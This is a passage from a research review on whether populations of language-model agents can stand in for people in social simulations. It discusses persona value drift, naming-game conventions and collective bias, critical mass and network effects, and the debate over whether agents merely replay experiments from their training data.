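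The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. Atif and colleagues chose the 82 personas to cover the combinations of values evenly, whereas the full sample followed the survey and contained many moderates. Since moderates failed most often, a sample with fewer of them would score higher even if it kept its demographic details. Without those details, a simulation also can't show how an argument spreads between groups such as farmers, churchgoers and pensioners.

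### Problems with the measurements

People and models often disagree about which values a conversation expresses. Two human annotators rated 40 of the conversations, and their agreement with the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge agreed more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Agreement with another candidate judge, GPT-5.2, was only 0.10. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between poor expression and low drift.

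That contrast may be partly an artefact. The judge rated an agent's first two conversations and its whole history in a single response, so it could easily give both the same labels. The whole history included the first two conversations, which made up about a third of it on average. If the judge mislabelled an agent in the same way both times, the agent would count as unfaithful but not as having drifted. Errors by the judge could therefore produce high unfaithfulness and low drift even if the agents expressed their assigned values throughout.

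The judge also received each participant's background details. Atif and colleagues told it not to rely on stereotypes, but a description of the speaker as a religious farmer could still affect how it interprets an ambiguous remark.

The agents' instructions probably affected the results too. The prompt described values as "deeply ingrained" and slow to change, and reminded the agent before every reply to stay consistent with its persona. Low drift may partly show that the agents followed these instructions. The instruction to infer the partner's values could have had the opposite effect on the values agents expressed, because it drew attention to the partner's values just before the agent spoke and allowed the agent to adapt temporarily to the partner's position. People don't formally assess each other's values before every reply in ordinary conversation. The study did not run the same conversations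 without this step, which would show how much it matters.

*SPASM* (2026) measures drift in a way that avoids some of these problems. Before each turn, the program copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the agent fixed questions about its persona. It then compares the answers with those from before the conversation began. The questions don't affect the real conversation, and no judge has to rate the beginning and the end together. But the agent's answers to these questions may differ from the values it expresses in an argument.

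### Values under pressure

Other experiments have found much more drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. A likely reason is that the instructions make up less and less of the text the model responds to.

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) told an assistant model to emphasise one value while another model, playing a user, pushed for the same value or its opposite. They estimated the assistant's values at each turn by applying a simple classifier to its internal activity. All three assistant models they tested initially preferred universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) to power, and self-direction to security. When the assistant was told to emphasise one value and the user pushed for its opposite, the value the model initially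 preferred prevailed in 39 of 48 cases.

Models often adopted their assigned values at first and then drifted from them. When Liscio and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to emphasise self-direction and the user pushed for security, the model's score for self-direction relative to security was 2.1 in the first turn but no higher than 0.4 from the second turn on. In another setting, both the instructions and the user pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards power. The model moved that way for three or four turns but favoured universalism again by the seventh. Steering the model's internal activity directly made such reversals less common, but sometimes the model began to repeat itself endlessly.

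These results may be compatible with the low drift in the World Values Survey simulation, because the assistants did not have detailed personas and the measurements were different. A single rating for an agent's whole history would miss a value that was strong in the opening reply and weak afterwards. Liscio and colleagues' models leaned away from security, whereas Atif and colleagues' agents moved the other way, towards survival values. This difference makes it more plausible that the topics, as well as the models, pushed the agents towards talking about security.

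How well an agent retains its values also depends on the value and the model. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, showed an agent the answers of five others, some of which they had pushed towards an extreme. They then scored how strongly the agent endorsed the value in question, from 0 to 10, and fitted a line:

*agent's score = β × (average score of the others) + c*

An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others, while one with a β of 1 changes its score by as much as their average changes. Across 56 values, the average β was 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, so neighbours in a simulated town would have almost twice as much influence if Gemma played the residents than if Llama did. β also varied widely between values within a single model. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98 for three values that Liu and colleagues chose as examples.

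In a realistic simulation, agents' values should drift somewhat. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used long-term German data and found that adults' values keep changing, though more slowly than earlier in life. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that people's most important values are much more stable than their less important ones. A dairy farmer who cares deeply about tradition should therefore hold on to that value longer than a neighbour who cares about it only a little. Simulated agents would not reproduce this difference if the stability of their values depended mainly on which model played them.

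### Assigned values can change a community

Errors in the agents' values matter partly because those values affect how a simulated community behaves, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Values Matter*. They built a community of 25 GPT-4o agents who worked in three factories and needed about one unit of resources a day to survive. The agents could send messages, give each other resources, attack each other, merge factories, or spend resources to create a new resident. The prompt told them to hold or reject one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and gave them no other persona.

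When every agent rejected benevolence (care for the people around them) or security, the population quickly collapsed. When every agent valued power or stimulation, it stayed small. Rejecting tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of agents with a given value from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The average population was nearly twice as high when every agent valued benevolence as when 75% did. The population fell to almost nothing when about half of the agents valued power. These thresholds are rough because each setting had only three runs, and the researchers place the drop in population from rejecting benevolence at about 25% in one passage and 50% in another.

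They also reran communities that started with between 3 and 33 residents. Small communities tended to die out and large ones to survive, so there were two basins of attraction. Without assigned values, the stable population was 19 residents above the threshold below which communities tended to collapse. When half the agents rejected benevolence, that margin shrank to about 5, so losing a few residents could be enough to start a collapse.

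Some of these results follow almost directly from the prompts. Agents assigned to reject benevolence were told to act with indifference towards others' needs, so it's not surprising that they betrayed each other. Rejecting power also made the community more fragile, although the agents weren't told that it would. It reduced the margin to about 11, apparently because agents who opposed all hierarchy were reluctant to invest in growth.

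The prompts strongly affected questionnaire answers. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored between 5.9 and 6.0 on any value it was told to hold and between 1.1 and 1.3 on any value it was told to reject. Zhang and colleagues gave these questionnaires outside the simulation, so the scores don't show that agents kept their values throughout a run. The agents' behaviour did change in the expected direction, however. GPT-4o also played agents in the World Values Survey simulation, where it often failed to express its assigned profile. It may be much easier for a model to play someone who cares only about power than someone with moderate views and an ordinary life.

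### When different starts are nearly the same

Agents assigned very different personas can give similar moral judgments. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including political ideology, and asked them to judge 131 moral scenarios. Ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. On 17 of the scenarios, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona. A researcher could assign conservative personas to one simulated population and liberal personas to another and get almost the same moral opinions from both.

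Xiao and colleagues also used a personality test, and adding more personas did not solve the problem there. The models that followed their assigned personalities most closely instead exaggerated the differences. Agents with high and low levels of a trait were more than six standard deviations apart, while personality researchers call a difference of two "huge". Most of the models were small, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the leading commercial ones.

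Newer models have similar problems with starting opinions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played each participant. None of them could produce realistic starting opinions from the participants' demographics and personality traits. When given the real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction in their final opinions, but they were still wrong about individuals by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

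This suggests that a researcher should tell agents exactly what they think about animal farming rather than have them infer it from a general profile. Atif and colleagues' agents had the harder task of turning broad values into opinions about water use or retail jobs, so their failure rates may be too high for a town whose residents are given explicit opinions. But explicit opinions may not last. Pohl and colleagues' simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones but in smaller steps, and most of the models put too many people in the neutral position. After the first round, agents would be updating opinions that the simulation had produced, which Pohl and colleagues warn could drift further and further from realistic ones.

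The consequences for a value-equilibrium test are easiest to see in the version of the town where residents adopt majority views, which has attractors at 0 and 100%. Suppose that 45% of the agents assigned to oppose farming actually argue against it, and that 20% of the agents assigned to support farming also argue against it. If the researcher assigns opposition to a share *v* of the agents, the share that actually expresses it is:

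*0.45v + 0.20(1 − v) = 0.20 + 0.25v*

| Assigned opposition | Expressed opposition | Where the town should settle | Where the simulation settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 42.5% | 100% | 0% |

The assigned starting points are 80 percentage points apart, but the expressed ones are only 20 points apart and all in the same basin. The simulation never tests the other basin, so the three reruns agree, and the researcher mistakenly concludes that the town has one attractor and that its history doesn't matter.

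Disagreement between reruns is harder to explain away than agreement. If towns that start close together end up far apart, the simulated society shows path dependence, whatever the personas were supposed to express. Agreement is informative only if the researcher has measured what the agents express before they influence each other and found that the starting points differ. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) notes that researchers often treat the starting conditions as an engineering convenience. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) proposes having the model estimate the whole spread of opinion first and then giving each agent a position from it. This could stop every agent from starting with the most typical answer, but the agents would still have to express their assigned positions once they began to talk.

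## How does a population of language models settle on an arbitrary convention?

Once simulated residents start talking, some will change their views because they hear a good argument, and others because their neighbours have changed theirs. The second process is easiest to study when there is no argument for one option over another, so researchers use conventions, which are shared choices among equally good options. For example, driving on the left works about as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone in the country does the same. If a population of language models keeps settling on the same option in a case like this, the option's merits can't be the reason.

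### The naming game

In the naming game, two players see the same object and each proposes a name for it without consulting the other. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Then each plays again, usually with someone else. Nobody is rewarded for making the whole group agree.

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran this game with groups of 24 to 96 people recruited online. Players had to name a picture of a face and could invent any name. A match earned each player 50 cents and a mismatch cost each player 25 cents. After each round, players saw only their own choice and their partner's. They didn't know how many other people were playing.

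When anyone in the group could meet anyone else, one name had spread to over 60% of the players by round 12, and everyone was using it by round 22. In a survey afterwards, all the respondents from these groups knew the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it. The results were the same when players had to choose from a fixed list of ten names.

Other groups, in which each person could meet only the same four people, either neighbours on a ring or players chosen at random, did not agree on a single name. Pairs of neighbours soon began to agree, but different parts of the group settled on different names, and on average only a third of the players used the most popular one. The games lasted about 30 rounds, so these groups might have agreed with more time.

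Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, then looked for the critical mass, the smallest share of unyielding agents that can overturn an established convention. They divided 194 people into ten groups. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the population, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time, although one of these groups differed from one of the failed groups by a single confederate.

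In a simple model that fits these results, each player remembers a number of past encounters and chooses the name most likely to match the next partner's. With a memory of about 12 encounters, this rule predicted 80% of the participants' choices and put the critical mass in a very large population at 24.3%. Shorter memories lower the critical mass. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold everywhere, and note that people's emotional commitment to a real custom can make it harder to change.

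### The same game with language models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaced the people with 24 agents, all played by the same language model. It repeated the experiment with four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The names were ten letters of the alphabet. For each encounter, the program picked two agents at random, showed each its last five encounters and its score, and asked it to choose a letter. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The program shuffled the list of letters every time so that no letter could become the convention because of its place in the list.

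The agents had less information about their situation than the human players did. The prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asked which letter Player 1 should choose. It never mentioned a population, so encounters with several partners looked like a history with a single partner. Agents sometimes treated the partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to lower the partner's score.

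Populations of each of the four models nonetheless agreed on a single letter. Three of the models did so by about round 15, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Larger populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten are equally good and each should have won about a tenth of the reruns. The most frequent winners differed between models. Ashery and colleagues use the term "collective bias" for a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than its rivals, even when isolated agents show no preference.

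Sometimes the preference of isolated agents explains the convention. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, most chose A in their first encounter, and the populations settled on A. To find a case without such a preference, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. Agents with an empty memory chose each letter about half the time, but the populations still favoured M.

| Model | First choices of M | Reruns that settled on M |
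|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | about 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The evidence of bias for Claude is weak, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the pair of letters. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y in all 40 reruns but F over J in only 24, a split that a fair coin could easily produce.

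### A short game with four agents

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias by measuring how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after each short history it is likely to have. After one encounter, the agent almost always keeps its letter if the two letters matched (99.4% of the time) and switches to its partner's letter if they didn't (97.3%).

This rule can't produce agreement by itself. When an agent using Q meets an agent using M, each takes the other's letter, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. The population can only move towards one letter if agents sometimes break the rule, and it will tend to move towards M if they break it more often in M's favour. The table shows that they do break it more often in M's favour. It gives the chance that an agent in its third encounter chooses the letter its last partner used.

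| First two encounters | Last partner used M | Last partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Match, then mismatch | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Mismatch, then match | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Two matches | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The histories in each row are the same except that Q and M are swapped, so the two columns would be identical for an agent that treated the letters alike. The largest difference is in the first row. An agent that has had two mismatches switches to M 85% of the time if its last partner used M, but switches to Q only 45% of the time if its last partner used Q.

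These numbers are enough to follow a hypothetical game with four agents:

1. Agent 1 chooses Q and meets agent 2, which chooses M. Agent 3 chooses Q and meets agent 4, which chooses M. All four lose 50 points.
2. Each agent now takes the letter its partner used. Agent 1, with M, meets agent 4, with Q. Agent 2, with Q, meets agent 3, with M. All four lose another 50 points.
3. Every agent has now failed once with each letter. Agents 2 and 4 have just seen a partner use M, so each chooses M with probability 0.848. Agents 1 and 3 have just seen a partner use Q, so each chooses Q with probability 0.451 and M with probability 0.549.

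All four agents choose M in about 22% of such games (0.848² × 0.549²) and Q in about 0.5%, so agreement on M is about 46 times as likely, although neither letter had an advantage at the start. When all four agree, each gains 100 points, and the group will probably stay with that letter because agents that have just matched nearly always repeat their choice.

In a larger population, the lean towards M starts small. An agent chooses M 56% of the time, averaged over the histories most likely by the third encounter. The lean then grows because agents increasingly meet partners that already use M.

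Ashery and colleagues conclude that a bias can emerge from interaction among agents that are individually unbiased. This is true if "unbiased" means having no preference before the first encounter. But the figures in the table also describe individual agents. A researcher could put a history of two mismatches into a single agent's prompt and find the lean towards M without running a population. The interaction matters because it produces those histories. In the simulated town, a survey taken before the residents start talking could therefore find them evenly divided and miss a bias in how they respond to disagreement.

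The bias doesn't seem to depend on one form of the experiment. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the letters with random strings, and when they rewrote the prompt as a story or a list of bullet points. A version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions was biased too, and chose one of two random strings 63% of the time by its second encounter. These results don't settle the separate dispute over whether the models recognised the naming game from their training data.

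### Overturning a convention

To measure the critical mass, Ashery and colleagues started with populations that already agreed on one letter, so every agent's memory contained only matches on that letter. They then introduced agents that always chose the other letter. All the other agents switched if there were enough of these committed agents; otherwise, the population remained mixed.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
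|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The human experiments found a critical mass of about 25%. For the four language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, and for three of them it depended on which letter the population already used. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one, because populations that start without memories tend to choose M.

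Llama 3's low figures may partly reflect its agents' shorter memory. They remembered only three encounters, while the other models' agents remembered five, and Centola and colleagues' model implies that a shorter memory makes a convention easier to overturn. The figure for each letter also comes from only three runs for Llama 3 and ten for the other models. But neither problem explains the difference between M and Q within a single language model.

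The zero in the table means that the Llama 3.1 population abandoned its convention unprompted. Every agent began with a memory full of successful matches on Q and none was committed to M, yet the population switched to M immediately. This is unusual because in most mathematical models, consensus is permanent once reached, as Baronchelli (2018) notes in *The emergence of consensus*.

The choices of agents with shorter memories suggest how a population could switch from Q to M. After two matches on Q, a Llama 3.1 agent still chooses M about 1% of the time. A partner that remembers one earlier match on Q and then sees this M will choose M next with probability 0.936. Agents that have matched on M choose Q about a tenth as often, and their partners are less likely to follow. So a few random choices of M can spread through a population that agrees on Q, while random choices of Q usually don't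 spread through one that agrees on M.

Ashery and colleagues explain these results in terms of basins of attraction. The strong convention, M, has a wider basin and also a deeper one, meaning that a population pushed away from M is more likely to return. Width and depth don't always go together. Llama 3 populations that agreed on M never strayed from it if left alone, but one agent committed to Q could temporarily get some of the others to switch. Llama 3.1 agents strayed more often but kept returning to M.

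In the version of the town where residents adopt majority views, the two basins were the same size, and the tipping point was at one half. The letter experiments show that a language model can make two basins very unequal in size even when nothing distinguishes the options.

### Larger groups

Simulating a population much larger than 24 is expensive if every choice by every agent requires running a language model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by calculating the model's choice probabilities in advance. With two words and a memory of up to five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers stored the model's probability of choosing each word. A simulated agent could then look up its probabilities instead of querying the model, and the two methods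 gave closely matching results in direct comparisons.

Researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "husband" and "wife". With 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that isolated agents already had and sometimes created one where they had none. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Isolated Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Isolated agents from all four models behaved almost identically when choosing between "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi populations converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

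City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, points out that "misalignment" in the title means a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on. It doesn't mean that the group departed from human values, since a population that settles on "gay" has only agreed on which word to say.

Outcomes became more predictable as populations grew. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can spread a word to everyone before the model's bias has much effect. In a large group, chance matches on the two words tend to cancel out, and the bias determines the outcome. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of reruns that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest of four populations to 100% in the largest. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and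 "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for a population so large that chance no longer matters:

*dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)*

Here *xₖ* is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *Pₖ(i, j)* is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents that lose memory *k* because a new encounter changes it. The second adds up the encounters that leave an agent with memory *k*. The population is in equilibrium when the two terms balance for every memory.

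Universal agreement on either word is always an equilibrium, but it may not be stable. For some combinations of model and words, only the strong word is stable, and a population that agreed on the weak one would leave it after a small disturbance. For others, both are stable, and the result depends on where the population starts. All the simulations started with empty memories, from which large populations always settled on the strong word.

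In a value-equilibrium test, a large population can reach the same end point on every rerun and still have more than one attractor. Suppose a researcher reruns a town of 24 residents and gets different end points, then reruns a town of 10,000 from the same start and always gets the same one. The social process is identical in both towns, but the larger one has less randomness, so there may be another attractor that it never reaches from that start.

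### Who meets whom

People in a town mostly talk to the same few others, and the human naming game has shown that this can prevent agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested this effect with agents played by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They arranged 16 agents in eight networks in which each agent had three fixed neighbours. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which they call centralised, contained tighter clusters or longer paths. The agents remembered 2, 5 or 10 encounters and chose among ten letters. They did 432 runs of 1,600 encounters each.

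When memory rose from 2 encounters to 10, the average time to settle rose from 419 encounters to 615 in decentralised networks but fell from 926 to 190 in centralised ones. A network counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped changing, and the centralised networks usually settled with several letters still in use. Agents in a tight cluster kept seeing the same letter from the same neighbours, and a longer memory made them more confident in it.

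Neighbours in the centralised networks still matched in about 90% of their encounters. A researcher who measured only how often neighbours agreed could conclude that the town had reached a consensus when it had split into factions.

Longer memory also left more letters in use at the end in both kinds of network, so memory length helped determine whether the population ended up united. This could matter for simulations of values, since designers often choose an agent's memory length for technical reasons, such as cost.

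In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the stored probabilities from the group-size study to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared sparse networks, where most agents had only a few neighbours, with populations where any two agents could meet. The sparse networks usually still reached agreement but took up to 12 times as long.

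The network rarely changed which word won. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and words, every run reached agreement in every network, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs whatever the network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when everyone could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours. In the other two combinations, both with Llama, populations of 100,000 never agreed when everyone could meet, but the one choosing between "young" and "old" agreed every time when each agent had four fixed neighbours.

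The critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents were. In the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median was 3% if they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn in networks than in populations where everyone could meet. When the committed agents were placed randomly and the population had agreed on the strong word, the median for Phi fell from 29% to 13% in the sparsest network, but the median for Llama rose from 24% to 31%. Researchers therefore can't apply a general correction to results from populations where everyone can meet.

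### From letters to values

Ashery and colleagues say explicitly that they were studying how conventions form among communicating AI agents. They didn't present the agents as stand-ins for people, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert take the same position. Human and simulated groups can both reach agreement without a leader, and a committed minority can overturn that agreement in either kind of group. But Ashery and colleagues think collective bias may be specific to language models. They warn that if it is, anyone using such agents to simulate human societies will need to take extra care, and they call for tests with people.

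Some of what people call values resembles the naming game. Residents of the town might serve meat at weddings mainly because guests expect it, and each family might be happy to stop if the others did. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that people can keep following a norm they share reasons to abandon, because whoever stops first is worse off. For customs like this, it makes sense to ask how large a committed minority has to be to change them, and whom its members know.

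But opposition to animal farming isn't only a custom. An agent in the naming game gains nothing from choosing M except a match with its partner. A resident who thinks that farming is cruel has a reason to oppose it even if all her neighbours disagree, and she may not give it up after five conversations with people who support farming. She can also explain her reason to others, whereas the committed agents in these experiments change other agents' choices only by repeating a letter. Depending on how good their evidence and arguments are, campaigners might need a smaller group or a much larger one to persuade the town, so a researcher can't infer the number needed from the critical masses measured with letters.

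Experiments can include options that differ in merit. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) had people play a game in which the group's preferences gradually changed, so that a norm could become harmful to the people following it. Each player had to weigh the benefits of abandoning the norm against the pressure to conform. The game still leaves out argument, because the experimenters decide what each option is worth to the players. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert acknowledge a further problem with questions of fact. Some claims have better support than others, whereas any of their ten letters would have been an acceptable result.

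The convention reached in a naming game can't track the truth, because there is no fact about whether Q is a better name than M. Llama 3 populations still settled on M in all 40 reruns. Reruns on a contested opinion could therefore also all end in the same view without any model responding to the arguments.

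## Are the agents interacting, or replaying experiments they have read about?

When a population of language models agrees on a letter, the agents may have adjusted to one another. But they may also have agreed because their training data described similar experiments that ended in agreement. This problem, called contamination, can make a result look realistic even when the process that produced it is not. In the simulated town, residents might split into two camps over animal farming because the model was trained on many studies of polarisation, even if the residents' arguments did not influence one another's views.

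### The objection

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to the naming-game experiments of Ashery and colleagues. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 language models the rules of the game and asked whether it resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". They asked each model these questions ten times, had GPT-4.1 mark the answers, and checked its marks by hand.

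Most models recognised a coordination game, and most answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would settle on a single choice. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents could be reproducing what they know about such games, and that the outcome alone can't distinguish this from spontaneous agreement. They doubt that disguising the letters would help, since a model could still recognise the structure of the game. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would need to know how people behave in it.

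Contamination can affect people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. But a psychologist can recruit people who have never studied economics, while few researchers can control what a language model is trained on.

Barrie and Törnberg also argue that a rule in the simulation's code makes agreement trivial. The rule is part of the standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent keeps a list of names, and when two agents match, both delete every name except the matching one. Barrie and Törnberg argue that this biases later encounters towards names that have already matched.

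The published results suggest that the rule didn't limit what the language models could choose. If it had, the charge would be serious. Every prompt listed all the available letters, and Llama 3.1 agents that had matched only on Q sometimes still chose M, which they couldn't have done if the program had deleted M from their options. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the rule on different grounds. They say that it is a standard part of the naming game and that it can't explain why populations favour particular letters, since it treats all letters alike.

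A later experiment shows how much the rule can do when a program enforces it. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, had one agent propose a word and a language model decide whether the listener accepted it. If the model said yes, both agents deleted all their other words. If it said no, the listener kept its list and added the word if it was new. Write *π* for the probability that the listener accepts a word already on its list, and *φ* for the probability that it accepts a word that isn't. In a very large population with two words in use, De Nobili and colleagues calculate that agreement grows when:

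*3π − 2φ > 1*

For the population to reach agreement, a listener that never accepts unfamiliar words (*φ* = 0) needs to accept familiar ones only a little more than a third of the time. The rule will therefore produce agreement even if the model makes many mistakes. This makes Barrie and Törnberg's charge a serious objection to experiments that enforce the rule, because agreement in them is weak evidence about the model.

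The model still affects how long agreement takes. Populations of 150 Llama 3.1 or Mistral agents agreed at every temperature, but at a temperature close to zero, Phi-3 agents had not agreed after 175,000 encounters, and each had more than 30 words on its list. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, because agents had to say whether to add the word to the list, and "no" is a reasonable answer if the word is already there.

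### The authors' reply

Flint Ashery and colleagues respond to the charge of contamination by arguing that the models identified a different game from the one they were playing. They asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. A model's prediction of "global" convergence seems to refer to two players finding a matching choice and staying with it. In a population, sticking with the first successful choice would hinder agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters.

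The choice probabilities Ashery and colleagues measured support this argument. Agreement came from the agents' exceptions to a simple strategy of repeating a choice after a success and copying the partner after a failure. A model is unlikely to have learned those exceptions from a textbook. Knowing the two-player game may explain how each agent plays, but not why 24 of them end up with the same letter.

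Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a model can't have memorized which letter wins, because the letters are equally good and the literature reports no winner. They chose the game partly for this reason. The literature does report a typical human answer for the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. When the researchers informally tested models on that game in early 2024, most of the models cited published research as the basis for their choices. Their argument makes it unlikely that a population's preference for M comes from a memorized experiment. It is a weaker defense of the finding that populations agree at all, because a model could have learned that everyone ends up with the same letter without learning which one.

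The reply also cites the finding that committed minorities can overturn a convention. Agents following a script towards a fixed result would ignore a few partners who used another letter, so the finding shows that the agents respond to their partners. It doesn't rule out contamination, because experiments with committed minorities are also in the literature, and copying recent partners is a sensible strategy in any coordination game. The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention is more informative. It varied widely between models, around the human figure of about 25%, so the models were not simply reproducing the published number.

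The Llama 3.1 population abandoned its agreement on Q without any committed agents, which is even harder to explain by contamination. The models' stated strategy is to repeat a success, and consensus is permanent in the standard mathematical game. Agents replaying either the strategy or the game would have stayed with Q.

Finally, the biases differ between models. If the models were repeating the same published results, their choices should have been more alike. But training can affect a population's choices even if the model has not memorized any experiment. A model may be biased toward the letter M because of how often that letter appeared in certain kinds of training text. This bias is part of the model prior, not contamination, but it is just as much of a problem for a researcher who wants to learn about people.

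The reply makes a good case that the agents interact and that their interaction affects the result, but it doesn't show that they interact as people do. Barrie and Törnberg's objection remains a problem for studies that use agents as stand-ins for people and whose main evidence is that the simulation produced a familiar human result.

### Knowing an experiment and acting it out

A model that recognises an experiment when a researcher asks about it may not use that knowledge when it takes part. Flint Ashery and colleagues make this point too, and say it is hard to test conclusively. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) offers some evidence from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, a participant says which of three lines matches another line, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about a third of the time.

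Bose gave three open models a text version of the Asch experiment, in which scripted peers gave wrong answers. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, no model ever conformed on the line task. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group. The two Llama models still hardly ever conformed.

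So gpt-oss-120B had learned enough to act out the experiment but didn't until the prompt named it. This weakens the inference from Barrie and Törnberg's questions to the agents' behaviour. It also shows that a careless prompt could badly distort a simulation. The name may have worked as an instruction, since the word "conformity" suggests what to do. When Bose kept the name but replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, the model still conformed 39% of the time.

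Llama 3.3 70B behaved more as if it remembered the original task. When the experiment was named and the persona valued group harmony, it conformed 46% of the time on the lines but 4% on the symbols. Bose tested one agent at a time against scripted peers, so these results don't show what would happen in a population.

### Making the remembered answer lose

Researchers can test whether agents are recalling a well-known result or responding to the situation by changing the payoffs so that the result is no longer profitable. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* with a set of tests called SILICA, which covers a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a set of bargaining games, a number-choosing game and the naming game. Each has a published human result for comparison. Bin Tareaf also varied the presentation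 of the rules, the personas and other features of the prompts.

Twelve open models played these games in 9,115 runs. All were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the largest had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). We therefore can't infer from their results how the leading commercial models would behave.

The ultimatum game illustrates the method. A proposer offers the responder part of 100 points. In the ordinary game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, yet people tend to refuse offers below about a third of the points. In Bin Tareaf's version, a responder that refuses gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder trying to get the most points should refuse anything below 40, while one that repeats the human result would refuse only offers below about 30.

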